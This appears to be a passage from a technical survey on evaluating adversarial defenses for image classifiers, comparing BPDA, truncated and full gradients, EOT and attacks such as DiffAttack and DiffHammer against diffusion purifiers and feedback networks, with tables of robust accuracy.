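Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, proposed the defense that adds offsets to a network's internal activations. For each image, an optimizer starts with all offsets at zero and adjusts them to minimize

Σ ‖E(z_i) − z_i‖² + (a penalty on large offsets), summed over the layers i

where z_i is the activation at layer i and E(z_i) is its reconstruction by a compressed model fitted to clean images. The network then classifies the image with the final offsets u.

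The designers argued that adaptive attacks were infeasible, partly because the gradient of this optimization was too difficult to compute. Croce and colleagues avoided computing it. The image affects the loss in two ways, directly through the final classification pass and indirectly through the offsets:

∇L(x) = (∂L/∂x with u fixed) + (du/dx)ᵀ · ∂L/∂u

They kept the first term and dropped the second. In the backward pass, the program treats the optimized offsets as constants and differentiates only the final pass. The loop's backward function is therefore a constant, with derivative zero, rather than the identity. In the forward pass, the optimizer still computes new offsets for every attacked image.

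No trained models were available, so Croce and colleagues trained their own and searched for settings that roughly matched the published results. The original paper reported about 50% robust accuracy at 2/255. The 34.5% given earlier as the published figure comes from their reproduction, although their summary table lists it as the reported value. The reproduction gave these results:

| Attack at 2/255 | Robust accuracy |
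|---|---|
| PGD on the undefended classifier, 20 steps, images then tested on the defense | 34.5% |
| PGD with BPDA, 20 steps | 9.5% |
| APGD with BPDA, 100 steps | 5.6% |

The first two attacks have the same number of steps, so the 25-point drop comes from attacking the defense itself. The loop had only five iterations, so backpropagating through it would probably have been feasible, but accuracy was already down to 5.6%, and a better gradient could not have lowered it much further.

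BPDA also worked on two purifiers in the same study, both tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AID-Purifier, which takes 10 optimization steps, had a robust accuracy of 56.0% when the attack targeted only the underlying classifier and 43.8% with BPDA. That classifier scored 49.3% without purification. For a purifier by Mao and colleagues, which takes 40 steps, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 58.4% with BPDA, and its classifier scored 59.4% without purification. BPDA was therefore accurate enough to show that neither purifier improved on its classifier.

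### Purifiers that BPDA failed to break

Du and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of BPDA with full gradients on long loops. They tested two diffusion purifiers with the same attack settings as the retrained Langevin purifier discussed earlier. These are the scores at 8/255 over 50 purifications of each finished image:

| Purifier | Loop steps | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Full gradient |
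|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | about 93% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Discrete-time diffusion | 100 | about 91% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Langevin, retrained with smooth activations | 1,500 | about 85% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

BPDA overstated robust accuracy by 41 to 44 points for all three purifiers. The overstatement was largest for the purifier with the longest loop, but the results don't support a simple rule that the identity approximation gets worse with every added step. The error depends on how far the product of the step Jacobians is from the identity, and 100 denoising steps may change an image's derivatives more than 1,500 small Langevin steps do.

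BPDA was weaker against the Langevin purifier when the step size was adaptive. With BPDA, APGD left 55.10% accuracy and PGD left 49.80%, while both left 6.08% with full gradients. APGD may do worse with BPDA because it shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, and a misleading gradient can stall the loss early in the attack.

Lee and Kim found similar gaps in 2023, again at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They used exact gradients where memory allowed and gradients through a shortened loop elsewhere:

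| Defense | BPDA | Exact or shortened-loop gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier by Yoon and colleagues | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

The purifier by Yoon and colleagues takes only ten steps, so BPDA can fail badly on short loops too. DISCO, which isn't a diffusion model, reconstructs the image with a network that represents it as a continuous function. It lost all its apparent robustness when the attack used DISCO's own gradient.

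### The same attack under different scoring rules

Kassis and colleagues also compared BPDA with full gradients on DiffPure, but their figures look very different. They purified each attacked image ten times and scored the results in two ways. Under the worst-case rule, the attack succeeds if any purification at any attack step leads to a wrong label. Under the majority rule, most of the ten labels have to be wrong. The table puts their results next to those of Du and colleagues:

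| Study and scoring rule | BPDA | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, outputs averaged over 50 purifications | 86.08% | 41.76% |
| Du and colleagues, one purification | 80.39% | 43.53% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten | 72.27% | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst case over ten | 32.81% | 17.19% |

For BPDA, changing the rule from majority to worst case lowers robust accuracy by 39 points. If each purification of an image independently has a 10% chance of producing a wrong label, ten purifications all give the right label only 35% of the time, but a majority vote is right more than 99% of the time. The worst-case rule also checks the image again at every attack step, which gives the defense many more chances to fail randomly. Some of BPDA's success under this rule may therefore come from random errors rather than its gradient. Purifying the clean images equally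 often without an attack would measure how often such errors occur.

In Du and colleagues' tests, averaging over 50 purifications instead of one raised DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA but lowered it slightly under the stronger full-gradient attack. Averaging reinforces the more common label, which was usually correct under BPDA and usually wrong under the full-gradient attack.

The studies also used different classifiers, attack algorithms and test images, so comparing 32.81% from one with 86.08% from the other doesn't show where BPDA worked better. Only comparisons within a row are informative, and BPDA is weaker in every row. For GDMP, Kassis and colleagues measured 27.73% with BPDA and 7.03% with full gradients in the worst case. By majority vote, the figures were 53.52% and 16.8%.

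BPDA beat one attack whose designers described it as using full gradients. The DiffHammer code with mismatched step lengths left DiffPure with a worst-case robust accuracy of 36.91%, about four points higher than BPDA did.

### Better backward functions

The identity isn't always available. Thermometer encoding, a defense without a loop, turns each pixel value x into a list of ones and zeros, where entry k is 1 if x exceeds k/l and l is the length of the list. The output has a different shape from the input, so the identity can't replace it. Athalye and colleagues used a ramp for each entry on the backward pass:

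min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

The ramp approximates the encoding's values poorly. At x = 0.66 with ten levels, for example, the ramp for k = 1 gives 0.56 where the encoding gives 1. But it correctly reflects that raising a pixel's value can only turn entries on. At a budget of about 8/255, accuracy was 50% under the designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA with the ramp.

If the purifier is a loop, an attacker could train a network to imitate it and backpropagate through that network. But the network can fit its training images perfectly without learning what the purifier does. For example, if the two-pixel purifier is given only pairs of equal pixels, it returns them unchanged, so the identity fits the data. Pairs with different values would reveal the averaging. The attacker should therefore train on perturbed images too, and check that the network reproduces how the purifier's output changes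 between neighboring inputs. None of the attacks described here used a learned backward function, so its value against long loops remains untested.

Another option is to smooth an activation function only on the backward pass. This would suit the original Langevin purifier, whose leaky ReLU makes the exact gradient identical to BPDA with the identity. The attacker would run the original network forwards and store its states. On the way back, each step Jacobian would use the same weights with the activation

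0.525x + 0.475 √(x² + e²)

which has the leaky ReLU's slopes of 0.05 and 1 far from zero. The constant e sets the width of the bend. If it is too small, few units are close enough to zero to contribute any curvature. If it is too large, the derivatives describe a different network. Unlike Du and colleagues' attack on a retrained network, this one would produce adversarial images for the original defense.

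### When a BPDA score is evidence of robustness

A successful BPDA attack always counts against a defense, because the real defense misclassified the image. A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the backward function predicts how the defense responds to perturbations as large as those in the attack. The attacker can test this by running the purifier on x and on x + d, with the same random numbers, and comparing P(x + d) − P(x) with K · d. In the two-pixel example with 50 steps, the identity predicts a change about 190 times larger than the actual one for the perturbation PGD finds. A perfect purifier would also produce a mismatch, so a mismatch makes the BPDA score uninformative but doesn't prove that the defense is weak.

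If the loop is differentiable, high accuracy under BPDA is not enough to show robustness. The evaluation should also include the full gradient, which checkpointing makes feasible to compute on at least a sample of images. If the loop has no useful derivative, Croce and colleagues recommend trying several backward functions. They warn that the identity can be weak for procedures with many iterations.

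Small differences between BPDA scores are also weak evidence of which defense is better. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) reports 83.20% for its purifier and 81.40% for DiffPure under BPDA. Full gradients lower DiffPure's score by about 40 points, so a 1.8-point lead under BPDA could easily disappear or reverse. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes another purifier, still tests white-box robustness with BPDA. One of its attacks also gives the attacker the random number generator, so randomness can no longer make the attack fail, but the error in the backward pass remains.

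## Shortened loops and intermediate states

To save time and memory or to avoid vanishing gradients, some attackers differentiate only part of the loop or add losses computed at intermediate steps. These methods compute different gradients, even though they sound similar.

### Three different gradients

**Truncated backpropagation** runs all T steps and computes the loss from the final state, but differentiates through only the last k steps, treating the state z(T−k) as a constant.

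**An early-exit attack** computes the loss from z(n), the state after n < T steps, and differentiates through all n steps. The gradient is exact for the answer the loop would give if it stopped after n steps.

**A multi-state attack** combines several states. If the loss ℓ at step t has weight w(t), the backward recursion gains one term:

a(t) = J(t)ᵀ · a(t+1) + w(t) · ∇ℓ(z(t))

This takes little more computation than backpropagating from the final state alone. An attacker can also compute a separate gradient at each state and average the results.

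The two-basin loop from earlier shows how much these gradients can differ. At 0.05, the full gradient after 200 steps is about 10⁻¹⁵. Truncating to the last ten steps gives exactly zero, because the image sets only the starting state. An early exit after ten steps gives 2.55. Adding up all 200 states gives more than 8.1, because every contribution is positive and the largest, at step 28, is 8.1.

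In that loop, the early states give the attacker the right direction because they always have the same sign as the final one, but this isn't true in general. The earlier loop with two state entries, z₁ ← 0.9 z₁ + 0.1 x and z₂ ← 0.5 x, is a counterexample when it starts from zero and the loss is z₁ − z₂. The attacker should raise x, but an early exit before the seventh step gives a gradient that would lead them to lower it. Truncation to the same number of steps gives the same wrong gradient here, because the loop is linear and every step has the same Jacobians.

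### The bias of truncation

Suppose a loop re-injects the image, starts from a fixed state and has contraction factor q, and no input Jacobian stretches a vector by more than b. The full gradient is the sum of B(t)ᵀ · a(t+1) over all steps. Truncation keeps the last k terms and drops the rest. Each backward step shrinks a(t) by at least a factor of q, so the dropped part is at most

b · (q^k + q^(k+1) + … + q^(T−1)) · ‖g‖ ≤ b · q^k/(1 − q) · ‖g‖

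The earlier bound on the full gradient was b/(1 − q) · ‖g‖, so the error is at most q^k times that bound. To get q^k below 1%, the attacker needs 21 steps when q is 0.8 and 44 when q is 0.9.

However, the actual gradient can be much smaller than its bound, since contributions from different parts of the state can cancel. Truncation also weakens these parts unequally. In a loop that has settled, if each backward step multiplies g by a factor q without turning it, truncation keeps a fraction 1 − q^k of the gradient:

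| Factor per step | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

The truncated gradient is biased toward the parts of the computation that settle quickly. An attacker can check for this bias by doubling k, the number of iterations kept, and seeing whether the signs of the gradient change.

If the loop doesn't re-inject the image, truncation cuts the only path from the pixels to the loss, so the gradient is zero for any k below T. This rules out truncation for DiffPure, Langevin purifiers and CNN-F. An attacker could still apply a(T−k) to a purifier's input pixels, which amounts to BPDA with the identity for the steps left out.

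Truncating the gradient path can occasionally help. In the earlier chaotic example, the loss was z(20) + 50x, and the chaotic term gave a useless gradient of about −540,000. Truncation removes that term's gradient and leaves 50, which has the correct sign.

### CNN-F and the first feedforward pass

CNN-F classifies an image with an ordinary feedforward pass, then uses feedback to adjust its features and classifies again. Huang and colleagues scored either the last output or the average over all passes. They attacked the first pass and, separately, the end of the unrolled loop. Besides PGD, they used SPSA, which needs no backward pass. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three training runs, for networks with adversarial training:

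| Network and output scored | PGD, first pass | PGD, end of loop | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, end of loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 42.31% | – | 66.61% | – |
| CNN-F, last output | 48.90% | 49.35% | 68.75% | 51.46% |
| CNN-F, averaged output | 48.72% | 55.02% | 71.56% | 58.83% |

With PGD, attacking the first pass was slightly stronger against the last output and 6 points stronger against the average than attacking the end of the loop. With SPSA, which doesn't depend on backpropagation, attacking the end of the loop was 13 to 17 points stronger. This suggests that PGD's gradient limited its attack on the end of the loop.

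The gap between PGD and SPSA supports the same conclusion. On the ordinary network and on CNN-F's first pass, PGD left accuracy 20 to 24 points lower than SPSA did. At the end of the loop, PGD left it only 2 to 4 points lower.

Huang and colleagues blamed the weak end-to-end attack on CNN-F's activations and its depth. CNN-F's version of the ReLU keeps either the positive or the negative part of a unit's input, depending on the sign of the feedback. A small change in the feedback almost never flips that sign, so the derivative leaves out the feedback's effect on which part is kept. Depth is a less convincing explanation because the CIFAR-10 models used only two feedback iterations on a 40-layer residual network, and ordinary backpropagation can train residual networks with well over 100 layers.

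The claimed improvement over the ordinary network is about 6.5 points, based on the lowest accuracy under any single attack. But the PGD attack on the first pass targets an output that the defense later revises, and the PGD attack on the final output seems to have a poor gradient. A better end-to-end attack could remove the whole improvement. Even the existing attacks might reduce it if the evaluation counted an image as broken whenever any of them succeeded, instead of using the lowest accuracy under any single attack.

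The widest gap appeared in a CNN-F model trained with more weight on clean images. With averaged outputs, its accuracy was 44.60% when PGD attacked the first pass and 68.76% when PGD attacked the end of the loop. SPSA left accuracy at 68.80% at the end of the loop, so backpropagation gave PGD almost no advantage there. Huang and colleagues suggest that such models may be preferable when the attacker can't see the intermediate outputs. But end-to-end PGD requires the network's weights, and anyone who has those can compute the first pass. Choosing models by their end-to-end accuracy could therefore favor those whose gradients are least useful for finding attacks.

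The pattern did not hold on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The last output's accuracy under PGD was 78.34% with gradients taken through the end of the loop and 79.19% with gradients taken through the first pass. The ordinary network scored 77.09%, so the improvement was about one point.

Huang and colleagues also found on Fashion-MNIST that CNN-F corrected more of its mistakes over more iterations. But they computed the adversarial images against the first pass, so later outputs could recover simply because they differ more from the output under attack, even if each is just as fragile when attacked directly. Mansingh and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in their equilibrium-propagation networks, where backpropagating through more steps made attacks stronger.

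### Which timestep other predictive-coding tests attacked

For Predify, Choksi and colleagues appear to have attacked and scored the same timestep, which avoids the mismatch in CNN-F's first-pass test. They chose 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly at every timestep, and gave each photograph a fixed wrong label as the attack's target. They then compared the attack's success rate at each timestep with its rate at timestep 0, where the network is identical to the original feedforward network.

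On average, attacks succeeded less often at later timesteps, with some reversals, but the perturbation needed to fool the network grew only slightly. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks remain far from the best defenses. They don't specify how they passed the gradient through the loop, and a full gradient would need second derivatives because each update contains a gradient step on the prediction error. They also ran HopSkipJump, which avoids the gradient problem by using only predicted labels, but only on one of the two networks and on 100 images, too few to measure a small improvement reliably.

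Vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain Predify's results. With the default weights, each layer keeps only a tenth of its previous activity and takes most of its input from the layer below. The version built on VGG16, a standard image classifier, has five such stages. In a simplified model without feedback or error correction, and with each layer's derivative held constant, the last timestep accounts for 59% of the image's influence on the top stage, the last two for 89%, and the last three for 97%. An attacker could therefore probably truncate this loop after a few steps, though feedback would change the exact shares.

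In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) attacked the tenth timestep of a smaller network that uses similar updates. They used two gradient attacks and measured the median perturbation needed to produce a chosen wrong label. Networks with more top-down feedback needed larger perturbations than the feedforward version. Correcting prediction errors without that feedback didn't help, perhaps because the correction emphasizes the perturbation.

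The feedforward version was also unrolled for ten steps to keep the depth constant, but this doesn't equalize the gradient paths. With its memory and feedback weights set to zero, the feedforward version recomputes its answer from the image at every step, so the gradient passes through only the last step. In the feedback networks, part of the gradient passes through many steps. The comparison therefore can't separate real robustness from a harder gradient calculation. A gradient-free attack on both networks would have helped distinguish the two.

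*Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* attacks the classifier without taking the predictive-coding loop into account, then measures accuracy after the loop has run. It keeps the adversarial images that fooled the classifier, lets the predictive-coding network modify them and classifies them again. On MNIST, a fully connected classifier labeled 81% of the modified images correctly, and a convolutional one 84%. The original images were limited to those that the predictive-coding network itself could classify, about 74% of the MNIST test set.

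### Averaging gradients along a purifier's path

An attacker can also use intermediate states without differentiating the loop. Croce and colleagues did this against a purifier that Shi and colleagues proposed in 2020. The purifier creates two altered versions of the image and adjusts the image so that the classifier gives both versions similar outputs. It runs five optimization steps for each of eleven limits on how much the image may change, then keeps the result whose two outputs differ least. The defense makes classification take 518 times as long.

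Shi and colleagues reported 51.02% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using adversarial images from a one-step attack on the classifier without purification. In their tests, one-step attacks often did better than PGD. This is a warning sign, because a multi-step attack should be at least as strong as a one-step attack.

Croce and colleagues attacked the complete defense. They averaged the classifier's gradient over the intermediate images and used the sign of the average to update the input, whereas BPDA with the identity uses only the gradient at the final purified image. They aimed to push the whole path toward a wrong label. After 1,000 steps of APGD, robust accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 0% for the classifier alone.

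Averaging makes sense here because the gradients have different weaknesses. Early in the loop, the purifier has changed the image little, so the identity approximates its effect well, but the defense doesn't use the classifier's output on that image. The loss at the final image is based on the output the defense uses, but the identity then has to approximate every purification step.

The fall from 51.02% to 3.7% doesn't measure the benefit of averaging, because Croce and colleagues also attacked the full defense and took 1,000 steps instead of one, and they give no result for the same attack without averaging. The purifier clearly fails, but ordinary BPDA might have broken it too.

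### Early exits from an equilibrium model

Yang and colleagues ran the clearest test of attacking one state and measuring accuracy at another. They took equilibrium models' predictions from an early solver state, choosing the state with the highest accuracy under a standard PGD attack on the final state. This procedure favors states where the attack happens to be ineffective.

Two methods estimate gradients for attacking the early states. One computes the unrolled gradient from an intermediate state instead of the final one. The other updates a gradient estimate alongside the forward solve. At each iteration, it takes one step toward solving u = Jᵀ · u + g at the current state, reusing the solver's approximate inverse matrix. Both gradients are approximate because neither method differentiates the solver's own updates.

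These are the CIFAR-10 results for the second method against an adversarially trained model with 50 forward and 50 backward solver iterations. All the attacks used ten PGD steps at 8/255:

| Output scored | No attack | Final-state gradient | Intermediate gradient | Average of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exit | 86.98% | 75.25% | 12.44% | 40.12% |
| Final state | 73.51% | 37.77% | 70.52% | 43.70% |
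| Average of states | 75.12% | 40.20% | 72.41% | 45.06% |

The early exit looked twice as robust as the final state until Yang and colleagues attacked it with an intermediate gradient. The same gradient hardly affected the final state, so intermediate gradients cannot replace attacks on the output that the defense uses. Averaging worked moderately well against every output but was never the strongest attack on this model.

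Averaging gradients did better against a model with eight forward iterations, trained with the unrolled gradient. When that model averaged its states to produce an answer, averaging the unrolled gradients lowered accuracy to 47.12%, compared with 49.02% for the final-state gradient. We might expect this, because every state contributes to that answer. Averaging separately computed gradients only approximates the full gradient of such a defense, which already includes every state with its correct weight.

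The best gradient for attacking an early state did not always come from that state. Against the third state of the eight-iteration model, the strongest unrolled attack started from the first state and took one step. Starting from the third state worked poorly because the unrolled loss then depends on later states. An attacker using these approximations should therefore try several starting points and score each finished image on the defense's actual output.

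### The dispute over DiffAttack

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) argued that the gradients of a loss at the end of a diffusion purifier's loop vanish or explode. They considered adding classification losses at intermediate steps, but the images there are noisy, so a classifier trained on clean images gives poor gradients. Training a classifier for every noise level would take too much computation.

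Their alternative compares two images at the same noise level s: x(s), from when the defense was adding noise, and x′(s), from when it was removing it. The attack maximizes

classification loss + λ · average over s of [ α(s) · distance(x(s), x′(s)) ]

where λ and α(s) are weights. The extra term rewards perturbations that make denoising depart from the path the noisy image took. At high noise levels it enters early in denoising, so its gradient passes through fewer steps. But it doesn't involve the label, and denoising can change a picture a great deal without changing its class.

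DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 70.64% to 46.88%. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points for three classifiers. The higher accuracies came from attacks with adjoint gradients, while DiffAttack stored the intermediate images and backpropagated through every step, so the attacks differed in both the gradient method and the loss. Kang and colleagues found that spreading the extra loss over all noise levels worked better than applying it only to the first or last third. This indicates where to put the extra loss, but doesn't establish that an attack with full gradients needs one.

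Kassis and colleagues separated the two changes by running DiffAttack and an ordinary attack with the same corrected gradient code. The table shows worst-case robust accuracy over ten purifications on CIFAR-10, next to earlier results that used the DiffHammer code:

| Purifier and gradient code | Classification loss only | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, DiffHammer code | 36.91% | 33.79% |
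| DiffPure, corrected code | 17.19% | 15.63% |
| GDMP, DiffHammer code | 31.05% | 37.70% |
| GDMP, corrected code | 7.03% | 3.91% |

Changing the code lowered accuracy by 18 to 34 points, while adding DiffAttack's loss to the corrected code lowered it by only 2 to 3 points. In the first column, the DiffHammer figures come from PGD and the corrected ones from AutoAttack, but this doesn't affect the comparison within the corrected code. By majority vote, DiffAttack and the ordinary attack tied at 39.45% on DiffPure, and DiffAttack was about 2 points stronger on GDMP. With 256 test images, such small differences could be due to chance.

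On ImageNet, the ordinary attack was stronger than DiffAttack. Against DiffPure with a transformer classifier, it reduced robust accuracy under majority vote to 32.81%, while DiffAttack reduced it to 42.21%. This 9.4-point gap on 256 images is probably real, but it comes from a single classifier. Kassis and colleagues conclude that DiffAttack's extra loss disrupts the attack. Their ImageNet result supports this, but their CIFAR-10 results show no harm from the extra loss and perhaps a slight benefit.

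They also argue on theoretical grounds that an attack that backpropagates through the purifier already steers the whole denoising path toward a wrong label, so an intermediate loss is unnecessary. This explains why the full gradient is the right one for the attacker's goal, but it doesn't show that the gradient is large or steady enough to use, which was the concern behind DiffAttack.

Du and colleagues found a larger advantage for plain full gradients. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75%, which they report as 18.82 points lower than DiffAttack did. This implies about 61.6% for DiffAttack, far above the 46.88% reported in its own paper. The mismatch suggests that differences in code, settings or scoring also mattered, so the 18.82 points can't all be attributed to DiffAttack's extra loss.

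If the gradient had vanished over DiffPure's 100 steps, an attack using only the classification loss should have been weak, and a loss closer to the image should have helped a lot. The corrected CIFAR-10 results show neither effect, so vanishing gradients were probably not the main obstacle for earlier attacks on DiffPure.

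## Random loops and noisy gradients

Many purifiers draw new random noise every time they run, so the same image gives a different loss and gradient each time. An attacker who follows the gradient of one run may produce an image that fools only that run. Attackers usually address this by averaging gradients over several runs.

### Averaging over random runs

Let ω stand for all the random numbers in one run of the defense, and let L(x, ω) be the resulting loss. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) tries to raise the average loss, E[L(x, ω)]. It estimates the gradient as

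(1/N) · Σ ∇L(x, ω(i)), summed over i = 1, …, N

where each ω(i) is a fresh draw, which the backward pass of that run has to reuse. The estimate is only useful if the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average loss. To see when it does, change one pixel by a small amount h. Because averages are linear,

( E[L(x+h, ω)] − E[L(x, ω)] ) / h = E[ ( L(x+h, ω) − L(x, ω) ) / h ]

As h shrinks, the left side becomes the derivative of the average loss. The right side becomes the average derivative under these conditions:

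- The distribution of ω doesn't depend on the image.
- For almost every ω, the loss is differentiable at x.
- For all small h, the fraction on the right stays within a bound C(ω) that has a finite average.

With this bound, the dominated convergence theorem allows the limit to move inside the average. Jumps in the loss can violate the bound. Suppose the loss is 1 when a pixel exceeds a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. Almost every run has slope zero, but the average loss equals the pixel value, so its slope is 1. The original Langevin purifier has a similar problem, because its leaky ReLU network makes the output jump. Averaging exact gradients leaves out the effect of those jumps, no matter how many runs are averaged.

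An attacker can also average the classifier's scores before computing the loss. Hill and colleagues define the defended classifier as the average score over all possible runs, which makes it deterministic. Averaging the scores gives a different gradient from averaging the losses. With cross-entropy, a run in which the classifier is confident and correct has a tiny gradient, so averaging the losses gives most of the weight to runs that already misclassify the image. Averaging the scores first applies the same loss derivative to every run.

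### How many runs a reliable sign takes

If one run's gradient for a pixel has standard deviation σ, the average of N independent runs has standard deviation σ/√N. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs.

PGD needs only the sign. Suppose a pixel's true gradient is μ, single runs scatter around it with σ = 10μ, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The chance of getting the sign right is then:

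| Runs averaged | Chance of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 271 | 95% |
| 541 | 99% |

The number of runs needed is proportional to (σ/μ)², so a pixel with half the gradient and the same noise needs four times as many. Fortunately, the pixels with the smallest gradients also affect the loss least.

### Why longer loops can be noisier

The gradient contains a product of step Jacobians, and noise can change each of them. Suppose every step multiplies the gradient by 0.8 or 1.2, with equal chances and independently of the other steps. The average factor is 1, so the expected gradient stays at 1 however long the loop runs. But the average squared factor is 1.04, so after T steps the variance is 1.04^T − 1:

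| Steps T | Variance | Runs needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 48 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 611 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 4,950 |

After 100 steps, the median gradient is only 0.13. Rare runs with very large gradients bring the average up to 1, and a sample of 20 runs usually includes none of them. The sign is always right in this example because every factor is positive. But with thousands of pixels, a few large gradients can determine most of the signs in the average.

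This growth isn't inevitable. In a linear loop, added noise doesn't change the Jacobians, so their product is the same in every run. Re-injecting the image also helps if much of the gradient comes from the last few steps, since those contributions pass through few random Jacobians.

For DiffPure, *ADBM* provides indirect evidence by varying the number of denoising steps. It compares a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step with one that adds none, although both start from a randomly noised image. The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 were:

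| Denoising steps | Robust, fresh noise | Robust, no fresh noise | Clean, fresh noise | Clean, no fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.83% | 41.21% | 90.49% | 93.50% |
| 10 | 41.02% | 41.02% | 84.77% | 92.18% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 42.16% | 68.75% | 92.38% |
| 1 | – | 41.41% | 17.58% | 91.80% |

Without fresh noise, the attack worked about as well against one step of the defense as against 100, so the longer loop didn't hide the gradient. Fresh noise raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points at 100 steps. The gain may come from real protection or from a noisier gradient. Tramèr and colleagues found that defenses rarely benefit from randomness added without a principled reason.

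### Spending a fixed budget

An attacker with a fixed number of runs can take many attack steps with few runs each, or fewer steps with more accurate gradients. Suppose the attacker can afford 2,000 runs per image, moves each pixel by 2/255 per step and may change it by up to 8/255. If σ = 10μ for every pixel and the loss is linear, the attack achieves these shares of the greatest possible gain:

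| Attack steps | Runs per step | Fresh noise at each step | Same noise at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 65% | 25% |
| 100 | 20 | 77% | 35% |
| 20 | 100 | 94% | 68% |

Fewer, more accurate steps work better on a linear loss because the true gradient never changes. On a curved loss, the gradient changes as the image moves, so the attack needs enough steps to follow it.

The last column shows the drawback of fixing the random seed. The attack repeats the same sign errors at every step, as it does with a poor BPDA approximation, and fits the image to one set of draws. A fixed seed is still useful for comparing two candidate images, because shared noise often cancels in the difference between their losses. It is also the right choice if the deployed defense always uses one seed that the attacker knows. Otherwise, the attacker should test the finished image on new draws.

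In practice, adding attack steps or samples eventually stops helping. *ADBM* cites a 2022 paper by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues on the importance of using enough of both against random preprocessing. An earlier full-gradient attack, which *ADBM* criticizes for using too few steps or samples, left DiffPure at 53.52%. *ADBM*'s own attack, with 200 steps and 20 runs per step, left it at 45.83%. Doubling the runs gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%. Both changes are well within the standard deviation of slightly over one point. The original setting already takes 400,000 network evaluations per image, not counting recomputation.

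Extra runs can take less time than extra steps, because a graphics card can process runs in parallel. Kassis and colleagues report that one forward and backward pass through the defense took about 17 seconds with either one run or ten, and about 53 seconds with 128 runs.

They also measured how far apart repeated EOT gradients were for one CIFAR-10 image. The distance fell steeply up to about 64 runs and then seemed to level off, so they recommend ten runs as a practical default and at least 64 when accuracy matters. But an error that shrinks as 1/√N would also look flat at that point, even though going from 64 to 128 runs would still remove 29% of it. The distance also doesn't show how many gradient signs are right, because that also depends on the size of the true gradient.

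### Averaging runs that conflict

Averaging over more runs won't help if the average gradient is a poor guide for the attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this happens with diffusion purifiers. They divide the runs into a vulnerable group, the largest set that a single perturbation can fool, and a resistant group containing the rest. Averaging over both groups mixes useful gradients with misleading ones, a problem they call the gradient dilemma.

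Suppose half the runs fail only if a pixel rises by at least 6/255, and the other half only if it falls by at least 6/255. If the two groups' gradients are equal and opposite, they cancel in EOT's average. EOT then leaves the pixel unchanged and no run fails, although moving the pixel by 6/255 in either direction would make half of them fail.

Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for two groups whose losses are strongly concave, meaning that each has a single peak and curves downward at least at a fixed rate. If the peaks are far enough apart, maximizing the average loss works worse than attacking either group alone. This result depends on the loss. An attacker who could directly maximize the average probability of an error would find the best perturbation by that measure, although a gradient attack might get stuck before reaching it.

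Their attack, DiffHammer, tries to follow only the vulnerable runs:

1. Run the defense ten times and compute each run's loss and its gradient at the purified image.
2. Find one shift that would fool as many runs as possible, according to a linear estimate. Give each run a weight that increases with its estimated loss after that shift.
3. Add up the weighted gradients and backpropagate the sum through the purifier in one representative run.
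4. Blend the result with the previous step's gradient and update the image.

Backpropagating through a single run avoids a roughly tenfold increase in time, but using every run's own purifier lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffHammer beat PGD with EOT. Each cell gives the average accuracy over ten runs, then the share of images that all ten runs classified correctly:

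| Defense | No attack | PGD with EOT | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.98% / 76.56% | 52.73% / 31.05% | 42.54% / 22.66% |
| GDMP | 93.26% / 83.79% | 49.41% / 36.91% | 41.64% / 27.54% |

Kassis and colleagues swapped the defenses when they reprinted the PGD figures of 31.05% and 36.91%. The 36.91% given earlier for DiffPure is therefore the figure for GDMP. PGD in the DiffHammer code left DiffPure at 31.05%, which makes it slightly stronger than BPDA, which left 32.81%.

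Wang and colleagues report, as evidence for the two groups, that between 33% and 46% of attacked images, depending on the defense, fooled some of the ten runs but not all. The same pattern would appear without any conflict if one perturbation gave every run a 60% chance of failing. They also found that the gradients formed clusters, but their algorithm used those gradients to choose the groups, so this evidence isn't independent.

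Kassis and colleagues reject the idea of a fixed division, arguing that an accurate gradient can change how the purifier behaves. They also reran DiffHammer after correcting the mismatched step lengths in its gradient code:

| Defense and scoring rule | Ordinary full-gradient attack | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, any error in ten | 17.19% | 10.16% |
| DiffPure, majority of ten | 39.45% | 38.28% |
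| GDMP, any error in ten | 7.03% | 7.81% |
| GDMP, majority of ten | 16.8% | 25.39% |

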